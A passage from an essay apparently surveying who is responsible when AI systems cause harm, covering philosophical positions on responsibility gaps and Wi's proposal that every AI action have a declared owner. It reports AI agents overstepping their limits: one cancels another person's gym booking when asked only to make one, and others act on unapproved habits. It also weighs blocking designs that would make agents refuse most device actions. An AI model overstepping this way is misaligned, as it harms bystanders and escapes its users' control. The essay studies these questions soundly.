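Many people doubt that anyone can create responsibility just by announcing it. Kiener can answer this doubt with the idea of abundance. If many people are already answerable, the volunteer does not create responsibility. She gives the victims permission to turn to her, so singling her out is no longer unjust. This works only if she was free to refuse. If a company tells a junior engineer that she will lose her job unless she agrees to answer for its lorries, the company has singled her out itself.

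### Denying that anything is missing

The philosopher Daniel Tigard thinks there is no responsibility gap. The legal scholar John Danaher summarises Tigard's argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). If people can trace the harm to a human, that human is responsible. If they can't, and it isn't fitting to hold a machine responsible either, the demand to hold someone responsible is unfounded.

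The second step has the same weakness as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's claim that the idea of a gap is contradictory, since people who believe in gaps already accept that there is no fitting target. Tigard would have to show that the demand is mistaken for some other reason, for instance because the harm was an ordinary accident.

Peter Königs takes a different view, described briefly in Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2024). He suggests that the real difficulty is finding out how responsible someone is, not that nobody is responsible. This fits cases like the heater fire, where investigators might be unable to establish what the maker's engineers knew about home agents, and better records would help. It fits Tom's injury less well, because a complete record of what the manager and the developers knew could confirm that none of them was at fault, which would still leave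 Tom with nobody to blame.

Oimann and Tollon, who take no position on whether gaps exist, argue that the debate repeats an older one that goes back to P. F. Strawson's 1962 paper *Freedom and Resentment*. On the traditional view, people are responsible because they have certain capacities, such as control over what they do, and this makes it appropriate to resent them for a wrong. Many philosophers read Strawson as holding the reverse, that practices such as resentment determine who is responsible.

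Oimann and Tollon sort seven writers by this distinction. Robert Sparrow and Heather Roff start from capacities and find a gap. Himmelreich also starts from capacities, but he argues that commanders can be responsible because they can control the risk of an autonomous weapon doing harm, even when they cannot control the harm itself. Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh start from practices and find no gap. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who starts from practices and accepts a gap. They conclude that the problem lies in how people think about responsibility, not in any advanced technology.

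Their distinction helps explain why the two sides seldom engage with each other, but the conclusion goes too far. Sparrow and Himmelreich both think that control matters. They disagree about whether a commander has enough of it, and the answer depends partly on how the weapon works.

Oimann and Tollon point out that technology also poses a problem for the view that starts from practices. Psychologists have found that people tend to hold robots morally responsible. If practices determine who is responsible, this looks like a reason to count robots as responsible. Defenders usually answer that a reaction must also be fitting. Toddlers, for example, would not become responsible just because most people began to blame them. But defenders then have to explain what makes blame fitting without appealing to capacities such as control.

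### The desire for punishment

People may want someone to punish even if philosophers convince one another that nobody deserves it. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), argues as follows:

1. When an agent causes harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment for it.
2. As robots do more, they will cause more harm.
3. So people will want to punish the robots, or those who made them.
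4. Often neither will deserve it.
5. So people will want retribution and find no appropriate target, which is a retribution gap.

For the first premise, Danaher cites experiments in which people punished those who broke a group's norms, even when doing so left the punishers worse off. Other research suggests people match punishments to what the offender deserves, even when they say they favour deterrence. For the fourth premise, he argues that robots lack the necessary mental capacities and that their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless about it. Any blame the makers do deserve may be too small for the harm, which would be a responsibility gap on the mismatch definition.

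A retribution gap is harder to close than a compensation gap. When a robot killed a worker at a German car plant in 2015, some people called it the first robot homicide. An insurance fund, or a law that makes the manufacturer pay regardless of fault, can compensate the family after such a death, but neither can make anyone deserve prison.

People may be satisfied with blaming the robot. Danaher recalls a scene in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers* in which Basil Fawlty thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. He also cites a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds, which found that people held a delivery robot more responsible when it was more autonomous, and blamed it less when it explained what it was doing. However, whether a robot explains itself has no bearing on whether it deserves punishment. Manufacturers could exploit such reactions by designing robots that attract blame they themselves deserve.

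The roboticist Thomas Hellström suggested treating a company's managers like military commanders, who are responsible for what their troops do. Danaher warns that this could punish the wrong people. After the Second World War, the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for crimes his troops committed in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and he was allegedly unaware of what they were doing.

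Strict retributivists might say there is no problem if nobody deserves punishment and nobody receives it. Danaher agrees that this is not a failure of retributive justice. But he worries that people will want someone punished even when nobody deserves it, which could lead to scapegoating and reduce trust in the courts. He adds that opponents of retribution might welcome this mismatch as an opportunity to promote other responses to harm.

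Steven Kraaijeveld replies that people's retributive intuitions are a poor guide to who deserves blame, and that people can partly control them. If so, the desire to punish would be unjustified, but courts and companies would still have to deal with it. Kiener's proposal would help if a good explanation made people want punishment less. Danaher's evidence gives some reason to doubt that it would, since people are unlikely to support alternatives such as restorative justice if these ignore what offenders deserve. But restorative justice deals with wrongdoers, and it is harder to predict how a bereaved family would feel about a manufacturer that had been careful, answered all their questions and paid compensation.

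### When a gap may be welcome

A doctor has two patients, aged 80 and 50, and can save only one of them. She may have good reasons for saving the younger one, who probably has more years left, but she may also feel for years that she failed the other. Danaher calls this a tragic choice because the doctor has an obligation to both patients, and meeting one does not cancel the other.

Danaher describes three ways people cope with such choices. They can persuade themselves that there was no real conflict, make the choice and live with it, or delegate it to someone else. Delegating to another person often just moves the distress to them. Social media companies, for example, employ moderators to look at traumatic material so that users don't have to. A machine could choose between the patients without any distress, as far as anyone knows. But people get the full benefit only if nobody traces the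 choice back to them, so Danaher concludes that some responsibility gaps are welcome.

The argument applies only to tragic choices, and only when people have good reason to believe that the system is reliable and takes account of the competing considerations. Danaher also warns that people who delegate too often may get worse at making moral decisions. He accepts that drawing lots would do just as well for some evenly balanced choices. But a lottery would be a poor way to divide money among hospitals, because that decision involves many considerations of unequal importance.

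The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that delegating does not remove responsibility. In his view, if a hospital's managers would have been responsible for dividing the money themselves, they are no less responsible after choosing a machine to do it. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless whatever the machine then decides. Two farmers who disagree about a field may be wise to let an arbitrator divide it, and doing so does not make the arbitrator's decision theirs. Danaher also says that nobody should have to take the blame for a tragic choice.

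If that is true, the machine matters less than it first seemed. People could stop blaming the doctor and let her keep making the choice, although she might still suffer from having to make it. Danaher hopes machines will help break the habit of blame.

Whether a responsibility gap is bad also depends on which kind of responsibility is missing. The daughter of the patient who died might accept that nobody was to blame and still ask why the hospital's system ranked patients by life expectancy. On Kiener's account, the managers who approved that ranking would owe her an answer. The absence of blame may be welcome in this case, but if nobody were answerable either, she would have no one to ask.

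Organisations may also use such gaps to avoid blame. Alan Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering. Their example is Facebook, which let advertisers target antisemitic groups and then denied responsibility by appealing to the complexity of its algorithm. Danaher wants people to discuss openly whether a choice really is tragic before anyone delegates it. This is a sensible safeguard, but the discussion has to include how the choice arose. A hospital that is short of ventilators because it cut its budget should not be able to avoid questions about the budget by calling the doctor's choice tragic.

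Machines can also make tragic choices more obvious. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program some US states used to predict reoffending, wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. In the debate that followed, researchers showed that a system generally cannot satisfy every plausible measure of fairness at once. Its designers therefore have to decide which measures to favour, and may feel the burden that delegation was supposed to remove. Danaher concedes this, but says designers could build systems that do not reveal how they weigh considerations. That might spare the designers some distress, but the managers would have less to tell the daughter when she asked about the ranking.

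### What each position secures

The table shows what a victim could expect under each position if nobody was at fault.

| Position | Who must answer | Who may face blame or punishment | What repair the victim gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict answerability (Kiener) | Everyone who contributed and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm | Nobody | Acknowledgement or an apology, but not necessarily money |
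| Moral entanglement (Goetze) | Developers and those who authorise or use the system | Nobody | An apology, compensation where possible, and efforts to prevent a repetition |
| Accepting blame in advance (Champagne and Tonkens) | The commander who accepted responsibility | The same commander, whether or not she deserves it | No specific provision |
| Taking on answerability (Kiener's 2022 proposal) | Someone involved who volunteers or whose job requires it | Nobody | An apology and further contact with the victim |
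| No real gap (Tigard and Königs) | Any human found to be responsible | Nobody, unless evidence of fault emerges | No specific provision |
| An old dispute (Oimann and Tollon) | Depends on whether capacities or practices determine responsibility | Depends on the same question | No specific provision |
| Retribution gap (Danaher) | No specific provision | Nobody deserves it, but people may look for a scapegoat | Compensation from insurance or under no-fault rules |
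| Welcome gaps, for tragic choices only (Danaher) | Nobody for the choice itself, though the decision to delegate needs open discussion first | Nobody | Compensation from a social insurance fund for serious unexpected harm |

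## Giving every decision an owner before it is carried out

Philosophers mostly ask who is responsible after something has gone wrong. An alternative is to name a decision owner beforehand, a person or organisation that will answer for a given decision, and to stop the AI system from acting if nobody has that role. Official policies such as Australia's Accountable Officer rule use a version of this idea. The engineer Jang-Woo Wi, whose design notes supplied the heater case, applies it to single actions such as turning on a heater. *Physical AI Safety*, which combines four notes Wi published earlier in 2026, is an exploratory proposal on an internet forum. Wi reports no field tests, although anna-soft's *Nemo & Anna* provides firmware for building simple smart-home devices from the same scheme.

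### Who declares what

Wi starts with the example of an air conditioner. Its maker knows it can run for up to six hours at a time and that a sudden loss of power may damage the compressor. The family that buys it wants it on half an hour before the child falls asleep and off during the day to save on electricity. An agent needs both kinds of information, and Wi proposes that each come from the people in a position to know it.

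The maker declares the name of the action, such as "Keep Warm", and a Fixed Label, which contains the facts that anyone carrying out the action must take into account, such as "No-unattended". The user declares a User Label, which states the action's purpose and context, such as "when putting the child to sleep". The user also approves execution. The AI only connects these declarations and must not guess anything they leave out. If a parent turns the heater on every evening, the AI may suggest a rule, but the rule doesn't exist until the parent approves it.

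Wi says makers should first remove the hazards they can, using sensors, timers and protective circuits, and then use labels to declare the ones that remain. *The 9-Question Protocol for Responsible AI Actions*, one of the earlier notes, also asks makers to declare which observations the device makes and which the AI must get from elsewhere. The maker of a heater that cannot detect people would have to declare that someone or something else must check the room.

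Wi divides the work this way on the principle that only someone who can take responsibility for a fact should declare it. Wi asks who would be responsible for the other 0.01% if an AI system guessed a device's limits correctly 99.99% of the time. A home agent that carries out 50 actions a day would make such a mistake about once every 200 days, and the only explanation would be that it had guessed wrong. If the maker had declared the limit, investigators could find out who had supplied the wrong fact. Makers and users also make mistakes, so Wi's argument is more about tracing mistakes than preventing them.

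Makers can already put these labels in Matter, a standard that lets smart-home devices from different companies work together. Matter has some label fields that only the maker can set and others that users can change, but it does not define what any label means. The examples in matter.js' *LabelStruct*, a page of software documentation, are things like "room: bedroom 2". Wi wants makers to be free to choose their own wording, which makes labels easier to write but leaves the AI to interpret them. *Making the Physical World Callable for AI*, the first of Wi's notes, gives a limit of 16 bytes for each label and each value. "No-unattended" fits, but "max-continuous-10min", from one of Wi's own examples, is too long at 20 characters.

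### Separating observation from approval

Wi's *ISE (Intent–State–Effect) Model* separates three things that automated systems often treat as one. State is what the system observes, such as a temperature of 45°C or an open door. Intent is a decision to approve an action, and it is either present or absent. Effect is what the action does to the world, and it must stay within the maker's limits.

A system may use state as evidence, but state never authorises an action. A room may be warm because of the weather, because someone is cooking next door or because a child has touched the boiler, and none of these means that anyone wants the air conditioner on. A target temperature doesn't authorise anything either, not even starting the heater, because it only sets when the heater should stop.

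This still allows thermostats, because on Wi's definition, intent exists whenever the user has approved a rule and the current situation matches it. When the temperature triggers a thermostat, the thermostat is acting on a rule its owner approved earlier.

For the same reason, the separation would not have prevented the fire in the heater case. The parent had approved a rule for bedtime, and it was the usual hour, so the parent's intent was present even though they had never considered an empty room. The separation would have stopped only an agent that turned the heater on because the room was cold. To leave the heater off that evening, the agent also needed to know that it required supervision.

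### The nine questions

Wi lists nine questions that need an answer before an AI system acts. A missing answer is an ownership gap, meaning that nobody has declared a fact or approval that the action needs, and one gap is enough to block execution. The table applies the questions to the heater on the night of the fire, assuming that the maker's data describe only what the heater does and that the room has a thermometer.

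| Question | Who answers it | Answer in the heater case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is the intent of this action? | User or maker | To warm the child's room |
| 2. What happens in reality when it executes? | Maker | A heating element comes on |
| 3. What boundary must it never cross? | Maker | None declared, because the warning is only in the paper manual |
| 4. In what context is it valid? | User | Bedtime |
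| 5. What event has occurred? | Maker or sensors | The clock has reached the usual hour |
| 6. How far has it reached its goal? | Maker or sensors | The room is at 17°C and the target is 20°C |
| 7. What is the longest it can responsibly run? | Maker or sensors | None declared |
| 8. Does starting it affect anything else? | Maker or user | None declared |
| 9. Does stopping it cause a problem? | Maker or user | None declared |

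Four answers are missing, so the heater stays off. Wi wants the AI to look for gaps when the user first approves a rule, so the parent should learn about the problem well before that evening. The parent could then look for the manual in the afternoon instead of at bedtime with a child in the bath.

However, the agent can ask only the parent, while the maker is responsible for answering the question about boundaries. *If unsure, ask. Never guess*, a June 2026 version of the proposal, lets users supply some safety rules but acknowledges that these cannot fully replace the maker's specifications. Until makers write suitable labels, an agent that strictly followed the blocking rule would refuse to run most devices in a home.

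Suppose the maker has answered its questions and the Fixed Label includes "No-unattended". At bedtime the agent has to find out whether anyone is in the room. If it cannot tell, it refuses and explains why. In Wi's example of a refusal, the system mentions the high temperature, the maker's restriction on remote operation and its own failure to confirm that the user is there, then suggests checking the room. Without an explanation, the parent might mistake the refusal for a fault and try to bypass it.

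A motion sensor would be of limited help, because the person it detects might be the child, who cannot supervise a heater. The label does not specify that an adult must be present, so the agent could turn the heater on without ignoring anything the maker had declared. If a fire followed, the maker could say the meaning was obvious, and the agent's developer could say the label was too vague.

The questions are also harder to answer when the device has no fixed use. The CPSC advises people to plug electric heaters directly into a wall outlet, but a parent might still plug an old one into a smart plug. The plug's maker can declare only that the plug switches on the power, because the maker does not know that this will turn on a heater beside a bed. Wi considers an action's manufacturer to be anyone who defines the action, including whoever puts the system together, who here could be the parent.

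### Which failure belongs to whom

*Physical AI Safety* assigns responsibility for an accident by what went wrong:

| What went wrong | Who is responsible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The maker did not declare a limit | The maker | The heater's data omit the need for supervision |
| The AI acted without the user's approval | The agent's developer | An agent notices a habit and starts acting on it unasked |
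| The AI settled a conflict by itself | The agent's developer | An agent decides whether to exceed a device's daily limit |
| The user made an informed choice to proceed | The user | The user hears about the limit and goes ahead |

Wi gives the example of a cat feeder whose owner has told an agent to run it at eight every evening. The maker allows only two uses a day, and the owner has already used it twice that day by hand. Wi thinks the agent should tell the owner about the limit and ask whether to proceed, rather than decide by itself to skip the meal or exceed the limit. If the owner says yes, they are responsible for the consequences.

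The rule about makers is the most convincing, at least when the maker knew about the hazard. The maker has a duty to declare what it knows and is at fault if it doesn't, so Kiener's point about commanders, that accepting blame in advance does not make anyone deserve it, doesn't count against this rule. Wi tells makers that a label also benefits them, because it leaves a record that they did their part. A reply in the forum discussion objects that this makes the label sound optional, and argues that any maker who lets AI control its product is obliged to provide one.

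But under Wi's rules, only one party is responsible for each failure, and the heater fire involved more than one responsible party. Wi says the AI did not misjudge, because it never had the information it needed. Under Wi's protocol, though, the missing answer should have stopped the AI from turning the heater on. A developer who let it act without that answer is therefore also at fault.

The same thing happens with software. A contributor to the June discussion describes an agent in Melbourne that was supposed to book a gym class and instead cancelled the booking of the person ahead of its user on the waiting list. The booking system should have checked whose booking it was, and its provider had never stated that agents could cancel only their own user's bookings. The contributor concludes that an agent is at fault when it breaks a stated condition, and that the provider is at fault when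 it failed to state the condition. This seems right about the provider, but Wi's rule about unapproved actions would also make the agent's developer responsible, because the user had only asked the agent to make a booking.

The rule about users is the most doubtful. A parent who answers "proceed" may know that the heater needs supervision without knowing how likely a fire is, and people often approve such requests without paying attention. The parent also cannot accept the risk on the neighbour's behalf. Another problem is that the rule could encourage makers to declare very narrow limits. *Stop Turning Buttons into Switches*, another of Wi's notes, assigns responsibility to the maker for use within the declared scope and to the user for use outside it. A company that sells bedroom heaters could then declare that they are only for ten minutes of supervised use, and almost every buyer would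 become responsible by exceeding that limit on the first night.

Wi uses "responsibility" to mean blame, liability and answerability. The rules work best for answerability, because the neighbour can use them to work out whom to question first. A user who owns a decision has to explain it, but deserves blame only if it was a bad one.

### A heater that may not switch off

Wi works through the nine questions for an action called "Keep Warm", which runs a heater. The maker's answers include these:

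- The heater is for attended use.
- It may run continuously for at most ten minutes.
- It should stop when the temperature reaches 60°C.
- It should not switch off above 45°C.

Every question has an answer, so the agent may start. Suppose the temperature starts at 20°C and rises by 3°C a minute. After ten minutes it is 50°C. The time limit now requires the heater to stop, but the 45°C rule forbids switching it off. If the heater keeps running, the temperature reaches 60°C three minutes and 20 seconds later. The target then also requires the heater to stop, but the rule still forbids it. The temperature is unlikely to fall below 45°C while the heater is running, so the heater might never be able to stop without breaking a rule.

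Perhaps the maker means that nobody should suddenly cut the power to a hot heater, so the heating element should stop while a fan keeps running. The example also requires a safe shutdown procedure, which fits this reading. But the label does not mention a fan, and Wi tells the AI not to extend or reinterpret what the maker has declared. Wi explains each answer separately and does not compare them.

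None of the precedence rules in Wi's notes resolves this conflict. When a maker's limit conflicts with a user's wishes, the agent has to ask the user. Here both limits come from the maker, and the user has no way of knowing which matters more. *Stop Turning Buttons into Switches* ranks the maker's boundary first, then the platform's policy, then the user's preferences, but it does not rank one of the maker's boundaries above another.

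There is a better case for letting the time limit take precedence. *The 9-Question Protocol for Responsible AI Actions* calls it the final safety line when sensors fail, and in *Physical AI Safety* the action ends at the time limit even if the sensors fail. But in the example the sensors are working, and they show that the heater is too hot to switch off. Wi does not say that the time limit overrides this. An emergency stop would cut the power whatever the labels required, but Wi places it outside the model, and the maker may have been trying to avoid a sudden loss of power.

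The June version sets a fixed order for a different problem, finding a missing value. The agent looks first at the user's answers to its questions, then at the original instruction, saved settings, measurements and earlier actions. In a bank transfer example, it finds the amount and the balance but not the recipient's account, so it has to ask. With this procedure, the agent would find both of the heater's limits but still not know which one to follow.

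Asking the user after ten minutes would not be safe either, because the heater would keep running while the agent waited for a reply. The agent would have to find the conflict beforehand and refuse to start. Wi expects the AI to reveal conflicts among answers but gives no method for finding them, and the blocking rule covers only missing answers. A tenth question could be whether all the answers can be satisfied together. None of the four allocation rules covers the case where the maker's answers are inconsistent, but the maker should be responsible, since Wi ties responsibility to the authority to declare.

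The notes also conflict on whether users can override a maker's limit. The cat feeder's owner can exceed the daily limit by saying yes, whereas *The 9-Question Protocol for Responsible AI Actions* describes the maker's boundary as non-negotiable. Makers could mark each limit as a recommendation or an absolute prohibition. The "No-unattended" label doesn't show which it is, so the agent cannot tell whether to offer the parent a choice.

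### Who checks the answers

In the original protocol, the AI checks whether every question has an answer. This is a weakness because a model that guesses a fact may also treat the guess as an answer. In *The Checklist You Write Forces AI to Stop*, a July 2026 version, a model compares the request with a checklist that people have written, and ordinary program code decides whether to act. If the model reports even one unknown item, the code blocks the action.

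To mark an item as confirmed, the model has to copy the supporting words from what the user wrote. This check would stop the model from inventing a quotation, but the model could still misjudge what a real one proves, so a post in the July discussion goes too far in concluding that the check makes guessing "structurally impossible". For example, if the parent wrote yesterday, "I'll be upstairs after eight," the model could copy the sentence correctly and use it as evidence that someone is upstairs tonight.

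A participant in the June discussion suggests tying each approval to the exact action, its details and an expiry date. Approval to heat the room for ten minutes would not cover a later request to heat it for an hour. The July version also keeps the final safety checks in the device's own code, so a heater should have a timer that works even when the agent has misunderstood the checklist.

### Shared owners and unknown hazards

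Wi admits that the proposal does not explain what to do when an action has several owners. One parent might approve the heater for bedtime while the other forbids it because of the electricity bill. The proposal also doesn't explain how ownership changes hands, for example when a guest takes over a rented flat. A babysitter complicates things too, because the agent might ask the parents at a restaurant to approve the heater when only the babysitter can see the room.

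Wi claims that the nine questions are enough and that all of them are necessary, but has no formal proof. The list may be missing a question about whether people can undo the action. *The 9-Question Protocol for Responsible AI Actions* tells makers to consider this when they design a product, but does not make it one of the nine. Wi could reply that it belongs under effects or boundaries, since "Irreversible" is one of the sample Fixed Labels. But if each question is broad enough to include anything important, an agent cannot easily tell whether an answer is complete.

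The June version relies less on the number nine. Its three fixed items are when to act, what the user calls the action and what the system calls it. The provider and the user add their own checklists. This makes the scheme easier to use for tasks such as editing code, but someone still has to think of everything that belongs on a list. According to a later post in the discussion, no structure can guarantee that the lists are complete, and the remedy is to hold someone accountable after an accident.

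A blank label can also mean two things. *Making the Physical World Callable for AI* tells makers to leave it blank if there is no fact an AI must know, but *Physical AI Safety* treats an empty boundary field as a sign that nobody has considered the action's effects. Makers could remove this ambiguity by writing "none known", which would at least show that someone had looked.

But "none known" may be wrong. In Porter's care-home example, nobody knew that a lawnmower outside would affect how a robot interpreted Tom's preferences. The robot's developers could have answered all nine questions honestly, and the robot would still have hurt him. A limit on how hard it could pull might have prevented the injury, because the limit would apply regardless of why the robot pulled. The heater's time limit works similarly. Such limits can protect people from harm even when nobody foresaw its cause, but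 only if someone foresaw that kind of harm.

Wi does not settle who is responsible for a hazard that nobody could have known to declare. Under its allocation rule, the maker is to blame for a missing limit, but Wi justifies this by assuming that the maker knew about the hazard. That justification fails if careful testing would not have revealed it. A decision can therefore cause a harm for which nobody is to blame, even if every decision had an owner in advance, though the maker might still have to pay under strict liability.

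### Signed permission from a named person

Wi's scheme requires the user's approval but does not explain how an outsider could verify it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a signed digital credential that links an AI agent to a human owner. In the paper's hypothetical example, Alice signs a credential that lets a trading bot she owns make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. Anyone who deals with the bot can check her signature, and she cannot plausibly deny later that she authorised it.

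The bot trades through a digital wallet, whose program carries out an action only if four conditions hold:

1. The register shows that Alice owns the bot.
2. She has given it permission for this kind of action.
3. The permission has started and has not expired.
4. She has not revoked it.

Revoking permission doesn't take effect immediately, because the computers that keep the register have to agree on the change. Trades above $10,000 therefore wait for about 13 minutes. In the example, the bot starts responding unusually slowly, which may mean that someone has replaced its model. Alice revokes its permission one minute after it submits a $50,000 trade. The revocation takes about four minutes to become final, which is before the wait ends, so the wallet rejects the trade. She had just under nine minutes to react, which is not long for someone asleep or in a meeting.

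The spending limit is also weaker than it sounds because none of the four conditions caps total spending. The bot could make ten trades of $50,000 unless Alice's permission included an overall budget. It could also avoid the waiting period by splitting a large trade into several worth $9,000 each.

Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that their system can prove who is liable but cannot make that person pay, except from money set aside beforehand. The owner may also use a pseudonym, and a victim would then have to find the person behind it. A signature proves that Alice gave the bot permission to act, but not that she foresaw what it would do.

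A credential would not have prevented the heater fire either. Suppose the parent had signed one that let the home agent run the heater between seven and nine every evening for a month. All four conditions would have held on the night of the fire. The neighbour could have proved who had authorised the agent, but the credential would have contained nothing about supervision, because the maker was responsible for declaring that. The maker could also sign its labels so that everyone knew who had declared each limit, but signing them would not add any limit the maker had left out.

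## Safety as what a system knows and safety as who owns the decision

Developers usually try to make an AI system safer by improving its judgement and aligning its aims with people's. In *Stop Turning Buttons into Switches*, Wi thinks this focuses on what the system should know and skips the question of who owns each decision, that is, who has the right to make it. On the knowledge view, the home agent may turn on the heater if its beliefs about the room are accurate enough and its aims are close enough to the parent's. On the ownership view, it may do so only if the maker has declared the heater's limits and the parent has approved the action, however good the agent's judgement is.

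People already apply both tests to each other. Someone might hire a financial adviser who knows more about investments than they do, and accept that the adviser also wants to earn fees. But an adviser who moved a client's savings without permission would have done something wrong even if the investment did well.

### When to delegate

Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, give the knowledge view a mathematical form. A principal must choose whether to hand decisions to an agent while she is uncertain about three things:

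- Accuracy: how well the agent's beliefs fit the facts.
- Alignment: how closely its aims match hers.
- Reach: which decisions and options are open to it.

To make the problem manageable, they treat each decision as a gamble that someone can accept or reject. It is a mistake to accept a gamble that loses money or to reject one that would have paid. The expected loss, L, is the average cost of these mistakes. If the principal and the agent face the same gambles, she should delegate when

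L(agent) ≤ L(principal)

In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, which we can treat as dollars. The average is $2, so on her own she always opens it. Bob can first look into another box, which shows him one of the amounts that is not in hers. But his aims differ from Alice's. He is equally likely to value opening her box at $4 more than she does or at $3 less. The table shows what Alice can expect, and includes a Bob who shares her aims for comparison.

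| Who decides | Alice's average payoff | Average loss from mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | $2.00 | $1.67 |
| Bob, if he shared her aims | $2.33 | $1.33 |
| Bob, when he values opening at $4 more | $2.00 | $1.67 |
| Bob, when he values opening at $3 less | $1.83 | $1.83 |
| Bob, when she doesn't know which | $1.92 | $1.75 |

If Bob shared Alice's aims, his extra information would be worth 33 cents to her. But if he values opening the box at $4 more than she does, he opens it whatever he has seen, so the information makes no difference. If he values opening it at $3 less, he leaves it closed unless he has seen the −5 elsewhere, and misses too many good payoffs. Alice should keep the decision, even though Bob knows more.

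An agent may also face different decisions from its principal, because it can do things that she can't. For these cases, Herrmann and colleagues subtract the expected gain from correctly accepted gambles, G, to get a net score, S = L − G. The principal should delegate when

S(agent) ≤ S(principal)

If Bob shared Alice's beliefs and aims but could also open two better boxes, she could benefit from delegating to him simply because he has more options. In the example, Alice's net score is −0.11 and Bob's is −1.57.

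This rule can go wrong because it counts a missed gain twice, once in raising L and again in lowering G. Suppose Alice would earn $1 from every decision, while an agent would find deals worth $10 each but accept only half of them. Her net score, L − G, is 0 − 1 = −1, and the agent's is 5 − 5 = 0. Lower scores are better, so under the rule she should not delegate. Comparing average payoffs avoids this problem, since the agent would earn her $5 per decision and she would earn only $1 herself.

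Herrmann and colleagues also ask when a principal should be willing to delegate every decision, whatever it is. Even if the agent shares her aims, she must trust it totally, meaning that if she learns it expects an investment to earn at least $100, she must then expect at least $100 herself, and likewise for every other quantity and amount. If their aims may differ, she must also come to share the agent's preferences once she learns what it believes and wants. Hardly any agent would meet this standard for every decision in a home, but many could meet a lower standard for controlling the lights.

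The model assumes that both parties have consistent beliefs and preferences and always maximise expected value. Herrmann and colleagues accept that this is rarely true of people or neural networks. The principal also needs some idea of how accurate and aligned the agent is. In a longer version of the paper, also titled *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), they suggest that she could learn this by trying both options repeatedly. That would work for lights, but the first failed trial with a heater might burn down the flat.

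Giving the agent more information does not always help either. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who chooses which facts about patients to reveal to an AI system that predicts who needs treatment. More facts make an aligned system more useful and a misaligned one more harmful. The paper concludes that the designer should reveal the facts that identify rare groups with a high need for treatment, and leave the other patients indistinguishable.

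### A hundred errors in a million actions

An agent that is right 99.99% of the time makes about 100 errors in a million actions. That is a realistic number of actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. If errors were equally common among irreversible actions, about one of the 100 errors would be irreversible. The true number could be higher if agents make more mistakes in unusual situations, or lower because Anthropic could not tell whether some of the actions were simulated.

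The knowledge view helps people to estimate and reduce the 100 errors in a million actions. Developers can test the agent, find out which errors do the most harm and train it to make fewer. At 99.999% accuracy, only ten errors remain, but someone must still answer for those ten, and the knowledge view doesn't establish who. If the million actions took place in 10,000 homes, the original 100 errors would affect at most one home in 100, but a neighbour whose flat had burnt down could not learn from that average who was responsible. DeBardeleben's distinction between alignment and accountability applies here too, because a lower error rate describes the agent and does not make any person answerable.

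On the ownership view, someone should be responsible for each error. Suppose 40 of the 100 errors happened because a maker did not declare a limit, 25 because a user knowingly exceeded one, and 35 because the agent misread a declared limit. Wi's rules assign the 40 to makers and the 25 to users. They don't cover misreadings, but the agent's developer seems the best candidate for the other 35.

Assigning responsibility for the errors does not by itself prevent them, and there could be another 100 in the next million actions, but it may help indirectly. A participant in the discussion of *Physical AI Safety* argues that people can't fix a failure unless they can find where it came from. A maker that learns its missing label caused 40 errors can add the label.

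### Context that the model lacks

The idea that safety takes more than a better model is older than Wi's proposal. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that safety depends largely on where and how people use a model. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may look like any other urgent message from work, and the harmful part is the linked web page, which the model doesn't have access to when it writes the email. A model could refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They therefore recommended putting most defences elsewhere, such as in email scanners.

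Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse, and said that their argument applied less strongly to accidents. But it fits the heater case, because turning on a heater is usually harmless and the agent lacked the fact that made it dangerous that evening. They also suggested that one reason people like to treat safety as a property of models is that it would make accountability simple. A company would be liable if its model failed to meet its safety guarantees, and not otherwise. They thought that without that assumption, nobody yet had a good account of who should be liable for misuse.

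A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but objects to the general claim, because some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system around it. That seems right, though agents have made the boundary between model and system less clear since 2024. An agent with a web browser might open the link that an email-writing model could not see. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, make a related distinction between work on general-purpose models and traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system in its context of use, such as the roads and weather a self-driving car will encounter.

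Wi has described the relation between ownership and alignment in two ways. *Physical AI Safety* calls a clear ownership structure a prerequisite for alignment. In the later discussion, after a participant dismissed alignment as an illusion, Wi replied that ownership was a possible additional layer, not a replacement for alignment research. The reply is easier to defend because developers can train a model to respect people's wishes before any maker has written a label, and a label is useless if the agent ignores it.

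### What ownership requires of the system

The same participant wrote that it doesn't matter how smart an AI system is if a checklist stops it from crossing physical boundaries. But an ownership scheme still depends on knowledge in several places. The person who writes the checklist can include only known hazards, which leaves out surprises like the lawnmower in Porter's care-home example.

The system also has to notice when a declaration applies or is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 300 programming and database tasks. They removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each task, which the agent could recover by asking a simulated colleague the right questions. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the facts, and 39% when it had to notice the gaps and ask. On the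 programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%.

Wi wants an agent to look for gaps when the user first approves a rule. The benchmark suggests that the agent would miss many of them then. Claude asked about 61% of the missing or unclear facts when it could explore the database, but only about 11% when it could read just the task description. Similarly, a home agent might not discover that it can't tell an adult from a child until someone walks into the room.

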